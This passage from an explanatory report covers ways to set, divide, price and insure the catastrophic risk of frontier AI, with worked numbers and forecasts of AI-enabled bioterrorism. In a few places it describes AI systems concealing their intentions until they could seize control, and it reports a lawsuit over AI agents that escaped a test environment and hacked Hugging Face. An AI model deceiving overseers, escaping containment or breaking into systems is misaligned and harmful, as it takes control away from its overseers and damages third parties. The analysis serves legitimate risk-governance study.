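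The translation relies on a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the harm could happen with a probability for each step. Experts might judge which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks then become the test. The risk model also gives the minimum strength of the safeguards for a given risk tolerance and test score. A company that can't meet that minimum must stop development until it can.

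Suppose the developer in the reference case accepts the British line of 1 in 1 million. The experts estimate that a model with its biology score has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe without further safeguards. The safeguards must therefore prevent 99 out of every 100 catastrophes. The developer would need seven safeguards like the one that halves the risk, all working independently. Under ALARP's cost-benefit test, it could have stopped once the next safeguard was too expensive.

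Most of this work can happen before training, so it needn't delay a release much. The developer would get a clear engineering target. Outsiders could check the test scores, but would find it much harder to check the link between a score and a probability. If the experts were wrong by a factor of ten, the target would be wrong too.

### The numbers proposed for AI

Few people have proposed numbers. Campos and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, a limit of 10 percent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit would allow about one such attack a decade. It is hard to compare with the British line because "damage" could mean a brief power cut or thousands of deaths. Campos and colleagues accept descriptions of harm like this one as a temporary measure where severity is hard to quantify, but eventually want every tolerance to combine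 a probability with a measured severity.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked for a far stricter limit in December 2025. He wanted AI companies to prove that they could keep the yearly risk of losing control of their systems to one in a hundred million, which he compared to the requirements for nuclear reactors. On the British line with a slope of −1, that is the maximum frequency for an accident killing a million people. If losing control killed everyone, the maximum would be once in 800 billion years, which is 8,000 times stricter than Russell's limit.

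One well-known precedent for a limit on the risk of destroying the world comes from the physicist Arthur Compton. He told the writer Pearl Buck, in an interview published in 1959, that he would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues gave the name "Compton constant" to the probability that a race to build very powerful AI ends in humans losing control. They want companies to estimate this probability, but an estimate doesn't set a limit on how high it may be.

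Compton's limit is 300 times looser than Russell's, and it applied to a single project, whereas Russell's applies every year. Neither came from a public decision. Ziosi and colleagues cite suggested thresholds for deception, discrimination and economic harm, which are harder to count, but they also cite researchers who doubt that such harms can be expressed in risk-management terms.

### Dividing the total among five developers

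A risk budget controls the total risk from all models, whereas a limit on each model lets the total grow with every new one. Suppose, as before, that the tolerance for all frontier AI is five expected deaths a year, or a 500 in a million yearly chance of a catastrophe killing 10,000 people. This is far above the British line for one site, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. If five developers share the budget equally, each gets 100 in a million, and the model in the reference case uses up its developer's whole share.

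That developer can divide its share of 100 further by cause, for example 60 for biological weapons, 25 for cyberattacks and 15 for loss of control. If all the risk in the reference case is biological, the model uses 100, which is within the overall share but 40 over the biological limit. With the safeguard, it uses only 50 and stays within both limits. The developer could also move the 40 set aside for the other two causes to biological weapons, as long as its models posed no risk from those causes.

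American rocket regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast during a launch. Koessler and colleagues report that they later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, mainly to simplify licensing. The total hardly changed, but operators could then accept more of one danger in return for less of another.

A developer must also divide its share among its models. If it releases a second model while customers are still using the first, both count against its share. If it publishes a model's weights, copies may remain in use for years, so it can't recover that part of its share by withdrawing the model.

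If a sixth developer enters the market, equal shares fall from 100 to about 83, and the developer in the reference case must install its safeguard although its model hasn't changed. The regulator could avoid this by raising the total to 600, but then the total would no longer be a limit. It could turn the newcomer away, which would protect the established companies from competition. Or it could make the newcomer buy part of another developer's share, and the price would give every developer a reason to reduce its risk.

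Equal shares also give companies a reason to split up. Baybutt observes that the owner of a chemical plant with twice the tolerable risk could, in theory, split it into two plants and meet the limit without making anything safer. An AI company could do the same by moving a model into a subsidiary with its own share. Baybutt suggests dividing a company's tolerance among its plants by the value of what they produce. If a regulator divided the AI budget by sales, a company could not increase its share by splitting, but one with 60 percent of the market would get 60 percent of the permitted risk. A small developer with a dangerous model would have to make it much safer than a large rival's.

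In 1988 Britain's HSE considered a risk budget for a whole industry. It suggested that one considerable accident every 10,000 years would be barely tolerable for an entire programme of modern reactors. If there were 20 reactors, each would be allowed one every 200,000 years. By 1992 HSE thought it difficult or impossible to say how many reactors the country could tolerate, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and competing companies would propose them one at a time. It decided to limit the risk at each plant instead. An AI regulator would know even less about how many models were coming, and would have only months between one model and the next.

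The shares add up only if each developer's catastrophe is a separate event. Suppose instead that all five models share a weakness, and that attackers who discover it always use every model at once, causing five catastrophes. This has a 100 in a million chance of happening each year and would kill 50,000 people, so the expected toll is still five deaths a year. If the limit line has a slope of −1, the single large disaster exceeds the limit by the same factor as five separate ones, but at −2 that factor is five times as large. A regulator worried about such disasters would have to keep part of the budget in reserve, or reward developers for using different safeguards.

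### Risk above a moving baseline

The shares can also fail to add up because the models can substitute for one another. Suppose terrorists have a 100 in a million yearly chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack without AI. One capable model raises this to 200, as in the reference case. Four rivals then release similar models. Terrorists need only one, so each new model adds just 5, and the chance rises to 220.

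AI has added a risk of 120 in a million altogether, but each of the five developers can now truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would reduce the risk by only 5 in a million. If all five report that number, the regulator's total will be 25 in a million, which leaves out 95 in a million of the risk that AI has added.

Each developer reports its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with its model and the risk in some baseline. Companies don't agree on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. Some European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. That keeps total risk from rising as long as the new system replaces an old one, but a new AI model often adds to what criminals can already use.

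If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can rise without limit. Suppose each new model may add up to 100 in a million to the risk from models already available. If one model a year adds 90 in a million, AI will have added 450 in a million after five years without any company breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse version, in which companies also include in the baseline the models they expect competitors to release. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

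A regulator could fix the baseline at a date, such as the end of the year before the budget began, and count the full increase since then against the developers collectively. It would still have to divide the 120 in the example among five companies. An equal division would give each 24, which isn't the amount any of them would add or remove alone, but the shares would add up to the total. The fixed baseline would also become harder to estimate every year, as AI changed how attackers and defenders work.

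The increase should be stated in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks.

### Who sets the total, and do benefits count?

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet the standard. But AI developers mostly define acceptable risk for themselves. Koessler and colleagues and Campos and colleagues both think regulators have the better claim to define it.

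HSE went further and said that Parliament and the public, rather than regulators, should have the last word on whether the benefits of nuclear power justify the risks, because the people who bear a risk are entitled to judge whether it is tolerable. No parliament represents the 8 billion people who bear the risk in the reference case. HSE faced a smaller version of this problem because it couldn't include French reactors in its calculations, even though an accident at some of them could affect southern England. A country that set a risk budget for AI could enforce it on companies that operate or sell there, but its citizens would still be exposed to risks from the models of companies that do neither.

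Governments could agree on a total level of AI risk to tolerate worldwide, though they would then have to divide it among countries as well as companies. Without such an agreement, a national regulator might limit the risk from the developers it can control and say publicly that its limit covers only part of the total risk.

People also tolerate risks for the sake of benefits, and regulators have tried to calculate how much benefit justifies a given risk. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators took aviation as a model because it has good data and an excellent safety record. They used airlines' revenue as a measure of the benefit to society, calculated the revenue per death, and applied that ratio to shipping. If the ratio were £1 billion per death, a developer earning £20 billion a year would be allowed 20 expected deaths a year, far more than the one in the reference case.

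Revenue is a poor measure of what AI is worth. It leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery, and it includes money that customers would otherwise have spent on a safer competitor. Regulators could count lives saved instead. HSE notes that electricity kills a few people every year and saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. If a model's medical research prevented 100 deaths a year, a budget that subtracted lives saved would show a net gain of 99 lives, and the developer could claim it didn't need the safeguard. The British line does not count lives saved, so the same model would still be 100 times over the limit.

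## Can insurance or liability put a price on the remaining risk?

If a developer must pay for the harm its model causes, it can compare the cost of each safeguard with the payments that safeguard would save, without a regulator setting a tier or a limit. In the reference case, 10,000 deaths at £2 million each come to £20 billion. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss each year, the expected loss is £2 million a year. The safeguard halves the expected loss, so installing it saves the developer money if it costs less than £1 million a year.

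ALARP requires more spending, up to £10 million a year with a disproportion factor of 10, because a fair price isn't weighted towards safety. The price also reflects only the harms the developer has to pay for. If these included the £100 billion of economic damage assumed in the ALARP calculation, the expected loss would rise to £12 million a year, and the safeguard would be worth up to £6 million.

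Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks liability should be the main way to govern frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that it directly addresses the core problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He was replying to three scholars who wanted liability only to fill gaps until regulators had written proper rules.

### Four ways to make a developer pay

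With liability, a court makes the developer pay after the harm has happened. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, so the risk that remains after reasonable safeguards has no price. Strict liability puts a price on that risk because the developer pays however careful it was. American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and in *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

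Compulsory insurance replaces a possible future bill with a certain yearly premium. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that a requirement to insure tends to improve incentives when insurers can see how careful their customers are, but weakens them when insurers can't. An insured developer would not have to pay for a catastrophe itself, so if its premium is the same with or without a safeguard, it has no financial reason to install one.

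The state could instead tax the risk. The developer in the reference case would pay £2 million a year, or £1 million a year with the safeguard, whether or not anyone was hurt. Nobody would have to prove in court who caused a disaster, but a public body would itself have to estimate the probability of one.

Catastrophe bonds raise the money from investors, who hand over, say, £1 billion for a trustee to keep in safe assets. If a catastrophe defined in the contract happens, the money pays for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back, with extra interest from the developer for taking the risk. Nobody has to worry that the insurer will go bankrupt, but the contract must define the catastrophe precisely. After a biological attack, investors and victims could spend years arguing over whether an AI model had made it possible.

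### A £2 million risk and a £20 billion claim

A car insurer can charge each driver roughly the average cost of a driver's accidents because the premiums from its many customers pay for the few who crash. An insurer that charged the developer in the reference case £2 million a year would need 10,000 years to collect enough for one £20 billion claim. It would therefore need other people to provide the £20 billion from the first day, and they would want a return for the risk of losing it.

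The insurer also doesn't know that the probability is 1 in 10,000. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, probably to protect themselves from the "winner's curse", where the lowest of several competing bids tends to come from the insurer that has underestimated the risk the most.

Suppose a cautious insurer prices the catastrophe as if its probability were 1 in 1,000, and investors want 1 percent a year on the £20 billion. Both numbers are invented.

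| Part of the yearly premium | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss on the best estimate | £2 million | £1 million |
| Extra charge for uncertainty | £18 million | £9 million |
| Return on £20 billion of capital | £200 million | £200 million |
| Total | £220 million | £210 million |

The expected loss is now less than 1 percent of the price. The charge for uncertainty makes the safeguard ten times as valuable to the developer, which would now pay up to £10 million a year for it, the same as under ALARP with a factor of 10. The charge also gives the developer a reason to produce better evidence. If the developer could convince the insurer that the estimate of 1 in 10,000 was right, it would save £18 million a year, more than it would save by installing the safeguard.

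The charge for capital, however, depends on the size of the claim, not its probability, so the developer pays £200 million with or without the safeguard. Catastrophe bonds don't avoid this charge, since their investors also want a return. An insurer can reduce it by using the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, because they are unlikely to all happen in the same year. But even a charge of 0.1 percent would be £20 million, ten times the expected loss.

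Insurers may be unwilling to sell the policy at any price. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the limit of commercial cover for a single company at about $20 billion, and only a few companies, such as airlines and nuclear operators, have individual policies even in the low billions. The reference claim is somewhat above that limit, since a pound is worth more than a dollar. Trout estimates that the whole American property and casualty industry has about $1.1 trillion of spare capital to back all its policies.

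Whether a risk is insurable depends on more than its size. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts a classic list of conditions for insurable risks. They include that the loss should be accidental, have a limit and be possible to estimate, and that the premium should be acceptable to both insurer and customer. The reference case does badly on most of these. Terrorists cause the loss on purpose, its probability is very uncertain, and a developer might well refuse to pay £220 million a year to cover an expected loss of £2 million.

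### When the bill exceeds the developer's assets

A developer might also refuse because it could never pay £20 billion anyway. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed what happens when someone's assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Such a person is "judgment proof" because a court can award damages but can't collect them in full.

Suppose the developer in the reference case owns £1 billion. It can lose no more than that in the catastrophe, so its own expected loss is £100,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the probability would save the developer £50,000 a year. The developer will refuse it if it costs more than that, even though it is worth £1 million a year to everybody else. The developer also has little reason to buy insurance, because a full policy would cost at least £2 million a year and nearly all of the benefit would go to the victims.

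In 2024, Trout thought the main reason to make AI companies insure was that they might be unable to pay for the harm they caused. A year later he looked at their finances and changed his mind. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could survive a $20 billion bill. Many of the start-ups probably couldn't, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

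Anthropic has become much richer since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites the company's October share prospectus, which reported about $131 billion on hand, enough to pay the reference claim several times over. Anthropic couldn't pay if the £100 billion of economic damage were added, and it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. The judgment-proof problem now matters most for smaller developers and for disasters much larger than the reference case.

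Trout also came to believe that other problems distort developers' decisions more. Developers are racing for market share and may fear falling behind more than a rare disaster. Each pays the full cost of its safety research while its competitors share the benefits. The leading companies in a young industry may also be those whose founders most underestimate the danger. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, pricing the risk correctly wouldn't be enough, because developers wouldn't respond to the price as the arithmetic assumes.

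### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. To address this judgment-proof problem, he proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

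Suppose that for every catastrophe like the one in the reference case, 100 attacks that use the model's help fail after injuring a few people. Such a near miss has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. If a court adds £200 million to the ordinary damages each time, the expected cost of these extra damages to the developer is £2 million a year, the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe. The developer has to be able to pay £200 million rather than £20 billion.

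However, the court has to know the ratio of near misses to catastrophes. If it were ten to one, the right sum would be £2 billion, and if it were 1,000 to one, £20 million. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts to make these estimates inconsistently and without using all the available information. He adds that suitable near misses may be hard to find and that such damages might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Companies might also choose to invest in lawyers rather than safeguards.

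The most serious limitation of liability, which Weil himself accepts in an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, is that it handles uninsurable risks badly if they are unlikely to produce warning shots. For example, an AI system that concealed its intentions until it could take control might never cause a small accident first.

Charging developers for near misses can also encourage them to prevent near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A filter that stopped amateurs but not experts might halve the number of failed attacks and save the developer £1 million a year without making a successful attack any less likely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that companies might do this. He would set the damages for an accident according to how closely its risk is correlated with the risk of catastrophe, so that developers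 pay most for accidents whose prevention would also prevent catastrophes. This would improve the incentive, but the court would also have to estimate the correlation.

Weil now combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk he gave at Harvard. A regulator would still have to measure those capabilities to decide how much insurance a developer must carry.

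### How nuclear operators insure each other

The United States has had a working scheme for a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957. Private investors wouldn't build power stations if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. Under the Price–Anderson Act, each operator buys as much private insurance as the market offers. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to a limit. Once those contributions run out, the industry's liability ends, and further compensation depends on the government.

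*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap therefore reflects what insurers and operators can pay rather than how much harm an accident could do. European countries use similar layers under the Paris Convention. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists these as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. These minimums total €1.5 billion, less than a tenth of the reference claim.

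Sharing the bill also changes what each company gains from a safeguard. Suppose five AI developers agreed to split any £20 billion claim equally. If one of them installed the safeguard in the reference case, the group's expected loss would fall by £1 million a year, but that developer would save only £200,000 of that, and its four rivals would save the rest. However, each rival would then have £200,000 a year to gain from making sure the developer installed it.

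The American nuclear industry has relied heavily on that kind of pressure. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers, the only seller of the compulsory liability cover, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations. The operators also own a mutual insurer that requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants and passes on good practice. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

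Trout takes this as evidence that insurance can improve safety, and the firings show that the institute had power. But the industry set up the institute after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when federal regulators were also tightening their rules, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers contributed. There is also little sign that insurance prices made plants safer. Trout reports that the government charged operators for its own cover by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so running a reactor more safely did not reduce the fee. Nuclear insurance seems to be better evidence for inspections and peer pressure than for premiums that rise with risk.

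In 2024, Trout proposed that AI developers should be strictly liable for catastrophes and near-catastrophes, up to a cap, and should have to insure against that liability. Nobody else would be liable. He would set the cap well above what a developer could pay by itself, but he doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

Trout's 2025 proposal is narrower. It would require developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through an insurer they own together. A single insurer for the whole industry would have a reason to pay for safety research, because it would save money on every developer that used the results. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because it would be paying itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, though it didn't fund the research.

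### The state as insurer of last resort

The state can carry a £20 billion risk more easily than an insurer because it can borrow or raise taxes after a disaster instead of setting the money aside in advance. It could therefore charge the developer in the reference case close to £2 million a year instead of £220 million. Taxpayers would bear the rest of the risk, but they probably do already because, as Trout points out, a government can't credibly promise to leave the victims of a major disaster without help.

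His plan would require every developer that trains a model above a certain size to pay the government a fee for each training run. The government would put a value on each kind of disaster and survey experts, including the developers' own, about its probability. To encourage honest answers, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which respondents give their own estimate and predict what everyone else will answer. They earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. In theory, people do best by telling the truth if they expect most others to do the same.

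Developers would still want to report low risks to pay low fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, which would give the developer a reason to be frank about its competitors. The fees would fund safety research. For disasters that would leave nobody alive to make a claim, the fee would serve only as a tax to make developers more careful.

The method rewards honesty and effort, but not accuracy. If most experts honestly believed that the probability was 1 in 10,000 when it was 1 in 100, the survey would pay them for agreeing with one another. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. He also recommends basing the fee on the amount of computing used in training. Unless the government adjusted the fee for each developer's safeguards, it would be the same for any two models trained with the same amount of computing, however well protected they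 were. Trout criticizes the nuclear fees for the same fault.

### What insurers will cover now

Companies' current insurance mostly pays for business errors, such as an AI system inventing a refund policy or infringing a copyright, or an AI agent creating a vulnerability in a customer's security. Trout reported in 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, often without mentioning AI. This "silent" cover doesn't reward a developer for being careful, because the insurer hasn't priced the risk.

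Insurers have begun to withdraw cover for AI. In late 2025 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a year later such exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says that most businesses haven't bought separate AI policies and that insurers are removing AI from cover faster than they are adding it (interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton, 2026). Many policies still don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this could lead to disputes over claims.

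New insurers are trying to fill the gap for businesses that use AI agents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that plans to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Shavell found that insurance helps when the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, and Harbor's plan is close to that arrangement. Harbor had raised $10 million, less than a two-thousandth of the reference claim, though larger insurers could back it.

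*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says insurance cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030. The group, which includes staff from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants insurers to base premiums partly on tests of how a system performs, because past claims are a poor guide to a technology that changes every few months. It also wants common safety standards, like those of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. A business could then lower its premium by passing an audit.

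But they recommend that ordinary policies exclude some losses, such as those caused by a failure at the company that supplied the underlying model. Three suppliers account for more than 80 percent of business use, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, and an insurer couldn't rely on premiums from unaffected customers to pay them. Damage from weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control would need to be covered in other ways, for example by a mutual owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds or a government guarantee.

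Developers themselves have little insurance cover. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though Semafor says the figure was disputed. Even $300 million would be at most 1.5 percent of the reference claim. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers lacked the capacity to cover the companies that supply models. According to Asianet Newsable's account of the interview, he worried that a single mistake could cause losses everywhere at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered setting aside investors' money instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would help to pay victims, but no outsider would inspect the company or price its risk.

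Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which resolved a business dispute in which nobody was hurt.

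Mass-casualty events are largely uninsured. Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payout on any single claim. Almost none of a developer's current premium therefore covers the catastrophe in the reference case, so installing the safeguard would barely lower the premium.

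### California's case against OpenAI

Liability is about to be tested in court. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which about 700 of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that the company's conduct is a public nuisance. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

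The attack is close to what Weil means by a near miss. The intruders reached five customer datasets, so the direct harm was small compared with what similar agents might do to a hospital or a power grid. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of money wrongly obtained, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of its unfair competition law. California isn't asking for damages that reflect the larger danger.

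The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly disclosing only 27. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted each Californian the company had misled, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Neither sum depends on how likely a catastrophe was or how many people it would have killed. Court orders could matter more than the penalty, because a judge could require particular safeguards whatever they cost, and OpenAI couldn't choose to pay and carry on without them.

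## How precise are estimates of frontier AI risk?

ALARP, risk budgets and insurance premiums all start from an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and how many people it would kill. The reference case assumes a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. Researchers can't derive this figure from past AI disasters because no AI model has yet caused one of that size. They have to estimate it from its components, some of which they can test.

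### Multiplying the links

For a deliberate attack, the calculation starts with what the model can do. Tests of its ability suggest how many more people could carry out the attack with its help. An analyst then estimates how many of them would try in a given year, how many of those the authorities would fail to stop, how often an attack would succeed and how many people it would kill. These invented values produce the reference case:

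| Link | Assumed value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| People who could do it only with the model's help | 50,000 | 50,000 people |
| Share who try in a given year | 1 in 1 million | 0.05 attempts a year |
| Share of attempts that nobody stops | 1 in 10 | 0.005 attacks a year |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 1 in 50 | 0.0001 a year, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths in a successful attack | 10,000 | 1 expected death a year |

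Suppose each of the five values could be up to three times too high or too low. The true toll could then be anywhere from one death every 243 (3⁵) years, if all five were too high, to 243 deaths a year, if all five were too low.

When the errors are independent, some will usually be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, five equal errors combine to √5 times the size of one (about 2.24 times), instead of five times:

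3^√5 ≈ 12

The toll would then probably be between a twelfth of a death and 12 deaths a year, so the top of the range is well over 100 times the bottom. But the errors may not be independent. An analyst who overrates how useful AI models are will probably overestimate both the number of capable people and their chance of success, which pushes the range back towards a factor of 243 in each direction.

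The median of such a range is also lower than its average, because the few very high possibilities pull the average up. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and the range covers 90 percent of the possibilities, a median of one death a year means an average of about three. Expected harm is an average, so a survey that reports only medians will tend to understate it.

### Forecasts of a biological attack

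Most published estimates concern biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI abilities would change it.

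In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. In a different scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median was 1.25 percent. That fell to 0.4 percent if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these numbers, the safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the risk.

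In the first scenario, AI increases the probability by 1.2 percentage points, which is 120 times the yearly probability in the reference case. This increase is from AI in general, and dividing it among particular models would require further assumptions about which ones attackers would use.

Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts were badly wrong about the part of the forecast that could be checked quickly, which is some reason to doubt their judgement on the rest of it.

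Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI who worked on that survey, also built a chain of his own. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the danger from individuals and very small groups trying to start an epidemic. He divided potential attackers into biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, other science and engineering graduates, and everybody else who had the money to try. He then imagined a future AI model that enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a known virus and also helped attackers plan. His results, with 90 percent ranges, assume no new safeguards:

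| | Without such a model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than trained biologists. But he assumes some people would become more willing to try if they knew AI had improved their chances. He found this kind of interaction hard to measure, and it greatly affects the total.

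The uncertainty grows at each step. Without the AI model, the top of the range is 18 times the bottom for the number of people, 70 times for the chance of an epidemic and 240 times for deaths. Righetti's chain has six links, and six independent links with threefold errors would give a range whose top is about 220 times its bottom, so the invented example above is roughly as uncertain as the real estimate. His figure of 2,000 deaths is a median, and the average would be about four times higher if the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

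Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their medians were similar, with the chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Individual estimates differed much more, and in several cases one reviewer's 90 percent range for a link didn't overlap with another's. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have drawn their numbers towards his.

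The ratio between the two columns is probably more reliable than either column alone. If Righetti overestimated how deadly an epidemic would be, he did so in both columns, and the error cancels out. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that a certain ability would make an attack several times more likely without knowing whether the original probability was 1 in 100 or 1 in 5,000.

### Testing one link in a laboratory

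Researchers can test how much AI improves an amateur's skills by giving AI to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without their safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

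Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and at almost every intermediate step, more of them got that far. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

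Part of the trouble was that the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to order. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. AI has made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems solved at a computer, so a knowledge test can greatly exaggerate what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn amateurs into capable virologists. Righetti's scenario requires the success rate to rise by 10 percentage points, but in the trial it fell by 1.4. Companies have since released much stronger models, however. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months, but acknowledges that long, rigorous studies don't fit companies' release schedules. GovAI also doesn't know whether such trials overstate or understate what would happen outside the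 laboratory. A terrorist might have more than eight weeks, but wouldn't start with a fully equipped laboratory.

Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 27 percent success rate for people with AI, five times the real figure. Superforecasters did best, predicting 16 percent, and virologists did worst, predicting 40 percent, almost eight times the real figure. The groups were small, so this ordering may partly be luck. Still, estimates for the untested links depend on the same kind of specialist judgement.

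The same forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for the chance that humans would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A quarter of them put it below 0.005 percent and another quarter at 1 percent or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. The forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately had a median of 0.18 percent and disagreed almost as widely.

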